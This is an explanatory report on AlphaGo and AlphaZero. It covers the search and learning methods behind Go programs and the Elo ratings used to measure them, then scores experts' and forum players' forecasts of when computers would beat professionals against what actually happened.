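# AlphaGo and AlphaZero: What Experts and Developers Expected, and What Happened

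## Background: the games, the ratings and the programs

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Within hours of starting to train, it was stronger than the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi.

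Accounts of AlphaGo usually say that it arrived ten years early. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the win came "a decade before many experts thought possible". Whether that is fair depends on who expected what, when they said so, and how far off they were.

### Why the chess method failed in Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones, and removes it from the board, by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass. Each player's score is their territory, roughly the empty points they securely control, plus the stones they captured. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White gets bonus points called komi, often 7.5.

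Chess programs had reached superhuman strength using alpha-beta search. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used it, and so did Stockfish. Alpha-beta is a faster form of minimax search. In minimax, the program lists its legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on as deep as time allows. At the end of each line it applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. Then it works backwards, taking the highest number at each of its own turns and assuming the lowest at each of the opponent's. Alpha-beta reaches the same choice with much less work by skipping moves and replies that can't affect it. Suppose the program knows that move A guarantees it at least +1, and the first reply it examines to move B leaves it at −3. It can drop B without examining the opponent's other replies, because they could only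 make B worse.

A program's evaluation function contains its knowledge of the game. The AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), describes Stockfish's evaluation function as a weighted sum of features chosen by hand, such as the worth of each piece, the square it stands on, pawn structure and king safety. A chess program can judge many positions fairly well by counting material.

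Both halves of the method are harder to apply to Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the original AlphaGo paper, gives about 35 legal moves a turn and 80 turns a game for chess, against about 250 moves and 150 turns for Go. Looking just four turns ahead without pruning therefore means examining some 1.5 million lines in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. For whole games, the figures are about 10^123 and 10^360. Other counts differ somewhat. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly and colleagues, 2012) gives 37 moves a turn for chess and 200 for Go, but exhaustive search of Go is impossible in practice on any of these counts.

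Go positions are also hard to evaluate because they have no material worth counting. All stones are alike, and a player who is behind in territory may have better prospects elsewhere on the board. A 2002 article in the ICGA Journal, which covers computer-games research, looked back on three decades of work, more than fifty programs and over a dozen doctoral theses. It found that nobody had yet produced a reasonably good evaluation function for complex positions, and it rated the best programs as intermediate amateurs.

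Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto built Go programs at the University of Alberta. In their IEEE Spectrum article *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, written some time before AlphaGo, they considered evaluating positions a bigger problem than the size of the game. The 9-by-9 board that beginners use supports their view. By their count it allows about 10^38 positions, fewer than the 10^47 that Gelly and colleagues give for chess, yet programs were weak on it too until 2006, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Faster computers help with size but do much less for a program that cannot tell a good position from a bad one, so anyone predicting when programs would master Go had to guess when somebody would solve the evaluation problem or find a way around it.

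### Monte Carlo tree search

A method introduced in 2006 let programs judge a position without a formula. The program plays the position out to the end many times, choosing moves for both sides more or less at random, and counts the wins. Schaeffer and his co-authors give the example that if random continuations win 73 percent of the time after move A and 54 percent after move B, then A is probably better. The method requires only the rules for which moves are legal and who has won at the end.

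Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses such playouts to grow a tree of moves, one position at a time. The program repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. From the current position it follows the tree it has built so far, at each point taking the move with the best score, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. From there it plays random or nearly random moves for both sides until the game is over.
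3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position it passed on the way down.
4. It adds one new position, the first of the playout, to the tree.

The score in step 1 has to do two jobs. It should favour moves that have been winning, but it should also send the program back to moves it has hardly tried. The best-known rule, UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006, adds a bonus for neglect:

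score = W/N + C × √(ln T / N)

Here W is the number of wins after the move, N the number of times the program has tried it, T the number of tries for all moves from that position, and C a constant. Suppose C = 1 and the position has two moves. The program has tried the first 60 times and won 36, which gives 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87. It has tried the second 10 times and won 5, which gives 0.50 + 0.65 = 1.15. It therefore tries the second move next, despite its lower win rate, because ten tries are little evidence. As the tries add up, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends mostly on the win rate. The tree ends up deeper where play looks promising than elsewhere.

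When a program has to move, it usually picks the move with the most wins or the most visits, rather than the one with the highest win rate. A move with 7 wins out of 10 has a better rate than one with 65,000 out of 100,000, but the second is safer because its sample is larger.

Given enough playouts and a large enough C, UCT provably finds the best move, though Gelly and colleagues warn that this may take a very long time. In practice, programs using the method reached professional level on the 9-by-9 board and strong amateur level on the full board. Random playouts often give a wrong estimate of a position's value, so programmers spent the following years making them less random.

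### Policy networks, value networks and self-play

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training changes the weights little by little so that the outputs come closer to the right answers on known examples. AlphaGo combined two such networks with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS).

Its policy network reduces the breadth of the search by giving each legal move in a position a probability of being worth playing. If only ten of 250 moves are worth considering at each turn, looking four turns ahead involves 10,000 lines instead of 3.9 billion. The value network reduces the depth of the search by estimating who will win from a given position, so the program doesn't have to follow each line to the end of the game. This network provides the evaluation function that Go had lacked, without anyone having to write it by hand.

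AlphaGo's search kept the same four steps but changed the first two. The bonus for a move was proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is again the number of times it has been tried. The search therefore tried moves that the network rated highly early on, but stopped favoring them if they kept turning out badly. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averaged two estimates of the position, one from the value network and one from a quick playout. Later versions dropped the playout.

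AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from games against itself. Training a program on its own games, or on games against its earlier versions, is self-play, and AlphaGo Zero, a version from 2017, used nothing else. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out the loop. A single network with two outputs, one for policy and one for value, starts from random weights. The program plays a game against itself, running a tree search before every move. For each position it stores the search's distribution over moves, π, and the eventual result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's own move probabilities p towards π and its forecast v towards z, by reducing

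(z − v)² − π · log p

together with a small penalty on large weights. The improved network guides the next round of games.

The training loop improves play because search usually finds better moves than the network proposes on its own. The network learns to propose, without search, the moves that took 1,600 simulations to find, so the next search starts from a stronger network. A training step is one update of the network's weights on one batch of positions. AlphaZero's full run took 700,000 steps, with 4,096 positions in each batch.

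AlphaZero uses AlphaGo Zero's method without the parts specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change the game, which is untrue of chess because pawns only move forward. It was also designed for games that always have a winner, while AlphaZero predicts an expected result that allows for draws. AlphaZero updates one network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero replaced its network only when a new one won more than 55 percent of 400 test games against it.

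Researchers had used self-play long before 2015. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon had taught itself to play at master level by 1994, and other programs had used self-play in checkers, chess, Othello and Scrabble. But the results in Go were poor. The AlphaGo Zero paper names two earlier Go programs that learned this way, NeuroGo and RLGO, and puts both at a weak amateur level.

### Ranks, handicap stones and Elo ratings

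Amateur Go players start at about 30 kyu and progress down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 to 9 dan, and Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that the steps near the top seem smaller than those lower down. The same dan number means a different strength on each scale. Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of 2015, was a 2 dan amateur on the KGS server, and Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo beat that year, was a 2 dan professional. Fan Hui was rated about 1,600 points above Pachi on the AlphaGo paper's scale, which implies that Pachi would win about one game in ten thousand against him.

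Among amateurs, a difference of one rank corresponds to one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places before the game begins. The first stone is worth less than the others because Black would have moved first anyway. Ordinarily White gives up the komi, and K stones are worth about K − ½ free moves. Silver and colleagues kept the komi in their test games, so K stones were worth only K − 1 moves. A four-stone handicap in the AlphaGo paper is therefore smaller than one in a newspaper report of an exhibition match.

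The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in a 2026 interview in *Go Lives* that two stones under the ordinary system are worth about 18 points. The best humans now need roughly that handicap against strong programs. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked player in the world, took two stones against the open-source program KataGo and won two games to one, though some of KataGo's special settings for handicap games were switched off.

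Ranks are coarse, and for measuring programs researchers prefer the Elo rating. Each player has a number, and the difference d between two numbers gives the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d = 200 the power is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76. A player who is 200 points ahead should therefore score 76 percent. At 400 points the figure is 91 percent and at 800 it is 99. In the AlphaGo paper a gap of 230 points, or 79 percent, corresponds roughly to one amateur dan rank. (The paper prints the formula with "exp", the power of e, but its own example only works with powers of ten.)

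The formula can predict results quite well. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, and AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, had 4,858. For this difference of 327 points, the formula predicts that AlphaGo Zero will win 87 games in 100. When the two played 100 games at a much slower pace, AlphaGo Zero won 89.

Only differences between ratings on the same scale are meaningful. The AlphaGo team fixed its scale by giving Fan Hui the 2,908 points he held on a public ranking site, and a different anchor would have moved every program's rating up or down by the same amount. A rating of 3,000 in Go can't be compared with one of 3,000 in chess. Draws also narrow the gaps between ratings, as Silver and colleagues point out for chess. When strong players draw most of their games, even a clearly better player scores not much more than half the points, so the difference in rating stays small.

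Large gaps in Elo rating are hard to measure directly, since a player who wins every game could be 800 points ahead or 2,000. The rating then depends on results among a series of opponents of intermediate strength. If they are all versions of the same program, the result is a self-play Elo. It may overstate progress, because a new version can learn to beat its predecessor by exploiting weaknesses that no other opponent shares.

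### The programs in order

DeepMind named most of its early Go programs after the opponents they beat. AlphaGo Fan beat Fan Hui, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol.

| Date | Program | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov |
| 2006 onwards | Crazy Stone, Fuego and others | Monte Carlo tree search lifts Go programs to strong amateur level |
| 5–9 October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | Beats Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games |
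| 27 January 2016 | AlphaGo Fan | DeepMind announces the Fan Hui result |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Beats Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Wins 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Beats Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind publishes the version that learned without human games |
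| December 2017 | AlphaZero | First paper on the matches with Stockfish and Elmo |
| December 2018 | AlphaZero | Full paper in *Science* |

### What a fair comparison needs

Silver and colleagues write in the AlphaGo paper that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away, and they cite works from 2000, 2002 and 2014. If the forecasts from 2000 and 2002 did say "at least a decade", they were right, because the win came fifteen and thirteen years later. Only the 2014 article could have been wrong. Schaeffer told IEEE Spectrum that he had once expected no such win in his lifetime but now found it plausible "soon". His earlier forecast was wrong, and the later one is too vague to score because it gives no date.

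The forecast event also needs to be defined exactly. For Silver and colleagues, the event a decade away was a win over any one professional in an even game on the full board. Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) applies the ten years to grandmaster-level play and implies that experts expected the world's strongest players to remain unbeaten for even longer. Hassabis applies them to the defeat of a world champion. AlphaGo beat a professional in October 2015, a world champion in March 2016 and the player then ranked first in May 2017. The choice of event hardly matters for a forecast that was wrong by ten years, but it can decide whether a forecast of "within two years" was right.

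Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo by four games to one. If two players were equally strong, a given one of them would still win at least four games out of five nearly 20% of the time, so the match gives only a rough idea of how much stronger the program was. The ratings and later matches are better evidence of that. Ratings also make trend forecasts possible. A trend forecast extends a series of measurements to predict when something will happen, whereas a judgment forecast is an expert's opinion of the date. The accuracy of a trend forecast depends partly on which measure the forecaster extends.

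Finally, it matters what information a forecaster had. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, and the team sent its paper to *Nature* on 11 November, but the public did not learn of the result until 27 January 2016. An outsider who wrote in December that no program would beat a professional for years was already wrong but had no way of knowing it, unlike people inside DeepMind.

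## Collecting the forecasts experts made about Go before 2016

On 27 January 2016, the day the public learned of Fan Hui's defeat, David Silver and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind described AlphaGo on Google's research blog. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) says experts had predicted that a computer would need "at least another 10 years" to beat one of the world's elite professionals. The post names no expert and gives no date for the prediction. It then calls the problem an irresistible challenge, so the prediction serves to emphasize the size of the achievement that the post goes on to describe.

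Silver and colleagues' paper in *Nature* cites three sources for the ten-year forecast, but only one is recent enough for that forecast to have been wrong. It is Alan Levinovitz's feature "The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can't Win", which Wired published on 12 May 2014, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game"* (2014). The feature's forecast comes mainly from the French programmer Rémi Coulom.

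### Coulom's "maybe ten years"

Coulom wrote the Go program Crazy Stone and, in 2006, devised and named Monte Carlo tree search. In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. Levinovitz asked Coulom afterwards when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions.

He had reason to think the gap was still wide. Two years earlier, the program Zen had beaten Takemiya Masaki, a 9 dan professional, with a four-stone handicap, as Ingo Althofer noted in *Provocative Question*, a thread on a Go players' forum. Crazy Stone had beaten another professional, Yoshio Ishida, with the same handicap in March 2013. None of these three results suggested that a program would win on equal terms within two years, though single games at a fixed handicap are a poor measure of progress.

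Coulom said "maybe" ten years in March 2014, which was not a firm date but would put the win around March 2024, about eight and a half years after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. If he meant that the wait was as likely to be shorter than ten years as longer, and if the chance of success was the same every year, then his forecast gave a probability of about 10 percent to a win within the 19 months it took. On that reading, AlphaGo's win surprised him but does not show that his judgment was absurd.

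Coulom's remark lost its hedges as other people repeated it. Levinovitz wrote that ten years might prove too optimistic, and that Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had said much the same thing in 2007. But Hsu had said *within* ten years, which means 2017 at the latest, seven years before Coulom's rough date. Big Think then summarised the Wired feature and wrote that experts predicted a wait of at least ten years, replacing Coulom's "maybe" with "at least" and attributing the forecast to "experts" instead of to him. DeepMind's blog post of January 2016 contains both changes, although there is no sign that DeepMind took them from Big Think.

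### Experts who expected it sooner

Other specialists disagreed with Coulom at the time. In a 2014 IEEE Spectrum article, Jonathan Schaeffer expected such a win "soon", although about ten years earlier he had believed he would not live to see one. Both opinions need to be given with their dates, because quoting only one would misrepresent how accurate experts were. In the same article, Schaeffer and his co-authors conceded that progress had slowed over the past few years and said only that programs would "eventually" match the best humans.

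Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker, gave a more definite forecast. At the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in early 2015, another researcher asked him how long it would be before a program played Go at superhuman strength, and he said five years at most. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol a little over a year later and Ke Jie a little over two years later, so Bowling was right whichever match counts. However, the researcher who had asked him recalled his answer publicly only after the Fan Hui result. This makes it weaker evidence than a forecast printed in advance, because people are more likely to remember and repeat a forecast that has just come true.

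The same caution applies to the recollection of Alex Champandard, a specialist in game AI. He recalled that when such specialists met a year or so before the announcement, they generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or somebody else could speed up progress in Go. This forecast was conditional, and DeepMind met the condition by putting 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, whereas one or two people had written most earlier programs. It is unclear from Coulom's answer whether his ten-year estimate allowed for an effort on that scale.

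Most people who worked on computer Go in 2014 and 2015 left no forecast. Writers who say "experts predicted" are assuming that these people agreed with Coulom. There is no known systematic poll of the field from those years, so we don't know what the typical researcher expected.

### Hsu's date and Hsu's method

Hsu made the most carefully argued of these forecasts in *Cracking Go*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2007. He was then at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing and believed that a world-champion-level Go machine could be built within ten years, using the same intensive search as Deep Blue. He knew such forecasts were risky, and his article opens with the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that computers would surpass humans at chess within ten years, when in fact it took forty.

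Hsu calculated that, with two pruning methods, the search tree for Go would grow no faster than Deep Blue's had for chess. He wanted a Go program to match Deep Blue's depth of 12 moves in every variation, counting each player's moves separately. The first method, alpha-beta search, reduces the number of moves that matter at each turn to about the square root of the total. The second, null-move pruning, skips one side's turn and runs a shallower search. If that side still stands well, the program abandons the line. Hsu estimated that the two methods together reduce the number of moves to about the fourth root of the total. That leaves 3.8 of the 200 moves in an average Go position, whereas alpha-beta alone leaves 6.2 of the 38 moves he assumed for chess.

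The machine would still have to evaluate the positions at the ends of the lines. To work out which groups of stones would survive, Hsu thought, it might have to search between 1,000 and 1,000,000 further positions for each one, provided it could save the results of local fights and reuse them elsewhere in the tree. He expected faster hardware to make this possible, with a factor of 100 from a modern chip, another 100 from running 480 such chips in parallel, and another 100 from ten more years of progress in chip-making. Together these would make the machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue, which matches the upper end of his estimate for the evaluation.

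Go programmers were unconvinced when Joshua Shriver posted the article to their mailing list (*Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, 2007). In the replies, Erik van der Werf reported that null-move pruning had consistently made his own Go program weaker, and Magnus Persson said his program searched deeper with it but played no better. Coulom and others thought this was because a threat in Go can take many moves to become visible, so the shallower search misses it.

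The list members were divided over another of Hsu's opinions, that Monte Carlo methods would not play a significant part in beating the best humans on the full board. Chris Fant thought Hsu lost credibility by saying so, and Don Dailey called Monte Carlo the most probable way forward. Steve Uurtamo agreed with Hsu. But even Dailey said nobody knew whether a program would beat the top players in their lifetimes. Most of the argument was about methods, and a programmer who attacked null-move pruning without mentioning the ten-year forecast took no position on it.

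Hsu's deadline was October 2017, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 months earlier, so he was right about the date. But he had derived that date from a different method than the one AlphaGo used. AlphaGo combined the Monte Carlo tree search he had dismissed with neural networks, which were not part of his plan. According to Silver and Hassabis, it also searched thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. Hsu's forecast is therefore weak evidence that anyone in 2007 could have foreseen how the win would come about.

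### A hundred years, or 60 percent by 2020

The most quoted forecast is from July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quotes Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of Go, as saying "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" and adding "maybe even longer". His reason was that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. That may have been a fair description of the programs of 1997, but it gives no information about how fast they would improve.

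The reporter also spoke to people who built Go programs. David Fotland, who had written The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs, called brute-force search worthless for the game. Chen Zhixing had written Handtalk, which had won several recent international competitions. The article quotes both men on the nature of Go, but its only estimate of how long computers would need comes from the astrophysicist. Later writers left out his name. *Notch one more for computers*, a 2014 blog post, reprints a passage that attributes the hundred-year estimate only to the newspaper article.

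A much better forecast was available within a month on the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game in which players traded on claims about the future and the odds on a claim served as its probability. Hal Finney (1997) told a mailing list in *Re: Computers and games* that the odds on 20 August 1997 gave a computer about a 60 percent chance of becoming Go champion before 2020. Finney took this to mean that it was not likely to happen soon, but odds above 50 percent put the players' middle estimate before 2020, more than 75 years earlier than Hut's. Anyone who collects only famous quotations will miss this forecast, because people seldom quote it and prefer the better story of Hut's wildly wrong one.

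### The Tromp bet

Another forecast from 1997 was a bet between Darren Cook, a software developer who had been researching computer Go since 1993, and John Tromp, a Dutch player ranked 1 kyu. Cook had asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan. Tromp thought the answers were too optimistic and wondered whether people would still give them with $1,000 at stake. He bet Cook that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, according to computer-go.info.

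People making a bet have to settle details that ordinary forecasts leave vague, and this one took a good deal of negotiation. The original terms let Cook use any hardware he could bring to the playing site. In 2010 the two men had to decide whether that included a cluster of machines. Tromp did not mind, and thought a limit of $5,000 reasonable. They also agreed that Cook could connect to a remote computer from the third game on. Tromp rejected a plan for three fast games a day as too hurried, and they settled on seven games instead of ten, with 90 minutes each followed by 20 moves every five minutes.

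They played in London in the last days of December 2010. Cook chose Fotland's Many Faces of Go, and Tromp won the first four games and the bet. In January 2012, Tromp agreed to a best-of-five rematch over the internet against Zen. The American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) reports that Zen had by then reached 4 to 5 dan on the KGS server. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that Zen won three games to one.

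Tromp therefore won his bet with about a year to spare. It helped that he had improved from 1 kyu to 2 dan since 1997, which raised the standard the programs had to reach. It also helped that Zen's author had said Zen would not play in the 2010 match, because its 3 dan rank on KGS suggested that it could already beat Tromp. The optimists were probably closer to the truth on Cook's original question, which was whether and when programs would reach 1 dan. The bet is a precise forecast about one man, so it is of little use for judging when programs would beat professionals, who were far stronger than Tromp.

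### What Go players expected

Members of the Go forum Life in 19x19 voted on both matches. Before the first, 22 of 36 voters in *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010) picked Tromp and seven picked the computer. For the rematch, 24 of 39 voters in *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* picked Zen. But one player in that thread was sure no computer would beat him for the next twenty years.

Forum members also ran polls on how fast programs would climb the KGS ranks. In mid-2011, a member called yoyoma started one in the thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), asking how long a program would take to reach a consistent 6 dan. Of 30 voters, 15 chose six months to a year. Zen held 6 dan the following March, about nine months later, and won 62 percent of its first 58 rated games at that rank. One member objected that Zen had played at 15 seconds a move, a pace that suits computers.

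In March 2012, yoyoma (2012) asked the same question about 7 dan in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*. This time 22 of 27 voters said less than two years. Yoyoma was surprised that so few chose the longer periods. Another member wrote that even two years would be a major slowdown. Zen did not reach 7 dan until 28 January 2016, almost four years after the poll and one day after DeepMind's announcement.

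These were small groups of volunteers, and some of the options were jokes. Still, the polls are evidence against the idea that the Go world thought computers were hopeless. Players' predictions of when programs would reach the next rank were about right in the first poll and too optimistic in the second. A voter could expect a 7 dan program within two years and still think that one able to beat a professional was far off, since many members doubted that Monte Carlo tree search could reach that level.

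Althofer asked about professionals directly in March 2012, though most of his questions were about when humans would need a handicap against programs. A player called Laman replied that a program would first have to beat a professional in an even game, and guessed that this might happen in ten years. Another, RBerenguel, thought that a top player would probably never lose to a program while taking a handicap. In July 2026, Shin Jinseo lost one of his three games taking a two-stone handicap. A third, gowan, gave no date but argued that programs would need a new approach to reach solid professional strength, because nobody had yet developed a good way to evaluate positions. AlphaGo's value network later provided one, so gowan, an amateur writing on a forum, had a better idea of what was missing than Hsu, who got the date right.

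### Scoring the forecasts

The table lists the judgment forecasts in order. AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015, but for forecasts about a champion the table uses the Lee Sedol match of March 2016. "Late" means the forecast date came after the event, and "early" means it came before. The table leaves out forecasts based on rating trends, such as those of Hiroshi Yamashita and Nick Bostrom, because they depend on the measurements used.

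| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | John Tromp | No program will beat him in a ten-game match before 2011 | None; he lost a shorter match in January 2012 |
| July 1997 | Piet Hut | "May be a hundred years", or longer, before a computer beats humans | About 81 years late |
| August 1997 | Foresight Exchange players | 60 percent chance of a computer champion before 2020 | It happened, almost four years inside the limit |
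| About 2004 | Jonathan Schaeffer, as he recalled in 2014 | No win over the grand masters in his lifetime | Wrong, but with no date to measure from |
| October 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | A machine of world-champion level is possible within ten years | None on the date; wrong method |
| Mid-2011 | Forum poll, 30 votes | 6 dan on KGS; half said six months to a year | None; it took about nine months |
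| March 2012 | Forum poll, 27 votes | 7 dan on KGS; 22 said under two years | At least 22 months early |
| March 2012 | Laman | First even-game win over a professional in about ten years | About 6½ years late |
| 2014 | Jonathan Schaeffer | A win over the grand masters is plausible soon | Cannot be scored |
| March 2014 (printed in May) | Rémi Coulom | A win without handicap in "maybe ten years" | About 8½ years late |
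| Early 2015 | Michael Bowling | Superhuman play within five years at most | None |

The last column is not a ranking of the forecasters, because they made different kinds of forecasts. Hsu and Bowling gave upper limits, which are correct if the win comes at any time within them. Coulom and Laman each gave a single likely date, which is almost certain to be off by some amount. If the win had come in 2019, Bowling would still have been correct, and Coulom's error would have been about five years instead of eight and a half.

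The rows also concern different events, so an average of the errors would be meaningless. Only Hut, an astrophysicist, Laman, an amateur player, and Coulom, a leading programmer, named a likely date for a win over a professional or a champion, and all three expected it later than it happened. Their three forecasts are weak evidence of what experts thought.

### A survey that asked a different question

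Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. People often quote the survey as a poll of what experts expected before the match, but no such poll has been found. On Go, the researchers were asked when a program would beat the best players after training on only about as many games as a human plays in a lifetime, which is tens of thousands. AlphaGo had played many millions of games against itself.

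The researchers who expected this to take years knew that a program had already beaten Lee Sedol. They were forecasting how soon programs would learn from as little practice as people do. Writers who leave out the limit on training misreport the researchers' answers as a prediction that computers would keep losing at Go for another decade or more, and then say AlphaGo refuted it. The victories of AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero don't show whether the forecasts were right, because all three programs trained on millions of games.

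## Extending the trend in Go program strength to see what it predicted

Before AlphaGo, forecasters had two public records of how strong Go programs were: their ranks on KGS, a server where programs and people play each other, and their results in handicap games against professionals. Extending the trend in either record gives a date when programs would beat the best humans, but that date depends heavily on which years the forecaster uses.

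### Ranks and handicap games up to 2015

Zen is the easiest program to follow. It joined KGS on 26 March 2009 and soon held 1 dan on a four-core computer, according to the report on the *Forty-sixth KGS Computer Go Tournament*. Chris Ball's blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* gives its later ranks as 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in February 2012. Zen reached 6 dan a few weeks after Ball wrote, then stopped advancing. No program held 7 dan on KGS until January 2016.

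Ranks also depend on the pace of play. A forum member noted in yoyoma's 2012 thread that Zen's account for games at 15 seconds a move reached 5 dan in June 2011, while its account for slower games reached that rank in January 2012.

The fullest record of games against professionals is computer-go.info's *Human-Computer Go Challenges*. Its companion page, *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, gives a method for converting these results into amateur ranks. It treats a 1 dan professional as an amateur of 6⅓ dan and adds a third of a rank for each further professional grade, which puts a 9 dan professional at 9 dan. A handicap of n stones counts as n − ½ ranks. When Takemiya Masaki, a 9 dan professional, lost to Zen while giving it four stones, he was in effect playing at 9 − 3½ = 5½ dan, so Zen was probably about that strong or stronger.

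The table applies this conversion to games that programs won, with 1 kyu counted as 0.

| Date | Program | Professional | Stones | Implied rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 | 0.2 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 | 0.8 |
| July 2010 | Zen | Ping-Chiang Chou, 4 dan | 6 | 1.8 |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 | 3.5 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 4 | 5.5 |
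| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 | 5.5 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 | 5.5 |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 4 | 5.5 |

Each row is a single game, and the selection favors the programs because it leaves out their losses. Even so, the handicap games match the KGS ranks. Programs gained about five ranks between 2008 and 2012 and then stopped improving. In March 2015 Cho Chikun beat Crazy Stone when he gave it three stones instead of four. That November Lian Xiao, a 7 dan professional, beat DolBaram at four stones and at five before losing at six. Games without a handicap show the same lack of progress. Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015.

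Handicap results from before 2008 are much less reliable, because people could learn a program's weaknesses and exploit them. In 1998 Martin Müller, an amateur 5 dan who worked on Go programs, gave the program The Many Faces of Go a handicap of 29 stones and won. Three years later a young trainee professional lost after giving the same program 15 stones. The random element in Monte Carlo tree search made this kind of exploitation harder.

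### Drawing a line through the ranks

This worked example uses the highest KGS rank that any program had held by the start of each year, with Zen's first rank used for 2009. Those ranks were 1, 3, 4 and 5 dan for 2009 to 2012, and 6 dan for 2013, 2014 and 2015. The assumptions are that programs improve by the same amount every year and that the best professionals are at 9 dan, as in computer-go.info's conversion.

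The straight line that best fits the first four points passes through 3.25 dan in mid-2010 and rises by 1.3 dan a year. At that rate, the remaining 5.75 dan take 4.4 years, so the line reaches 9 dan in late 2014. A forecaster who rounded the rate down to one dan a year and started from 5 dan in early 2012 would have predicted 9 dan in early 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

Other choices of years give very different answers:

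| Years used | Gain per year | Line reaches 9 dan |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2012 | 1.3 dan | Late 2014 |
| 2009–2015 | 0.8 dan | Mid-2017 |
| 2012–2014 | 0.5 dan | Late 2019 |
| 2012–2015 | 0.3 dan | Spring 2024 |

The last of these dates is almost exactly the one implied by Coulom's "maybe ten years". A line through the most recent results supported his guess, though it may have sounded pessimistic in 2014.

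It is hard to say which years a careful forecaster should have extrapolated from in early 2015. Recent years usually deserve more weight, and three years without progress might have meant that Monte Carlo tree search was near its limit. But computer Go had stalled before. Between 1985 and 2000, the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players at ever smaller handicaps. A program won at 17 stones in 1991, and no program did better until 1995, when HandTalk won at 15 and 13 stones on the same day. A forecaster who extended the 1991–1994 trend would have predicted no improvement in 1995, when the winning handicap fell by four stones.

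A longer baseline smooths out such pauses. HandTalk's win at 11 stones in November 1997 puts it at about 6 kyu, ten ranks below the version of Zen that beat Takemiya. Ten ranks in a little over 14 years is 0.7 ranks a year, and at that rate programs would have covered the remaining 3½ ranks by early 2017. But the longer baseline relies on weak data from the 1990s and ignores the change of method in 2006.

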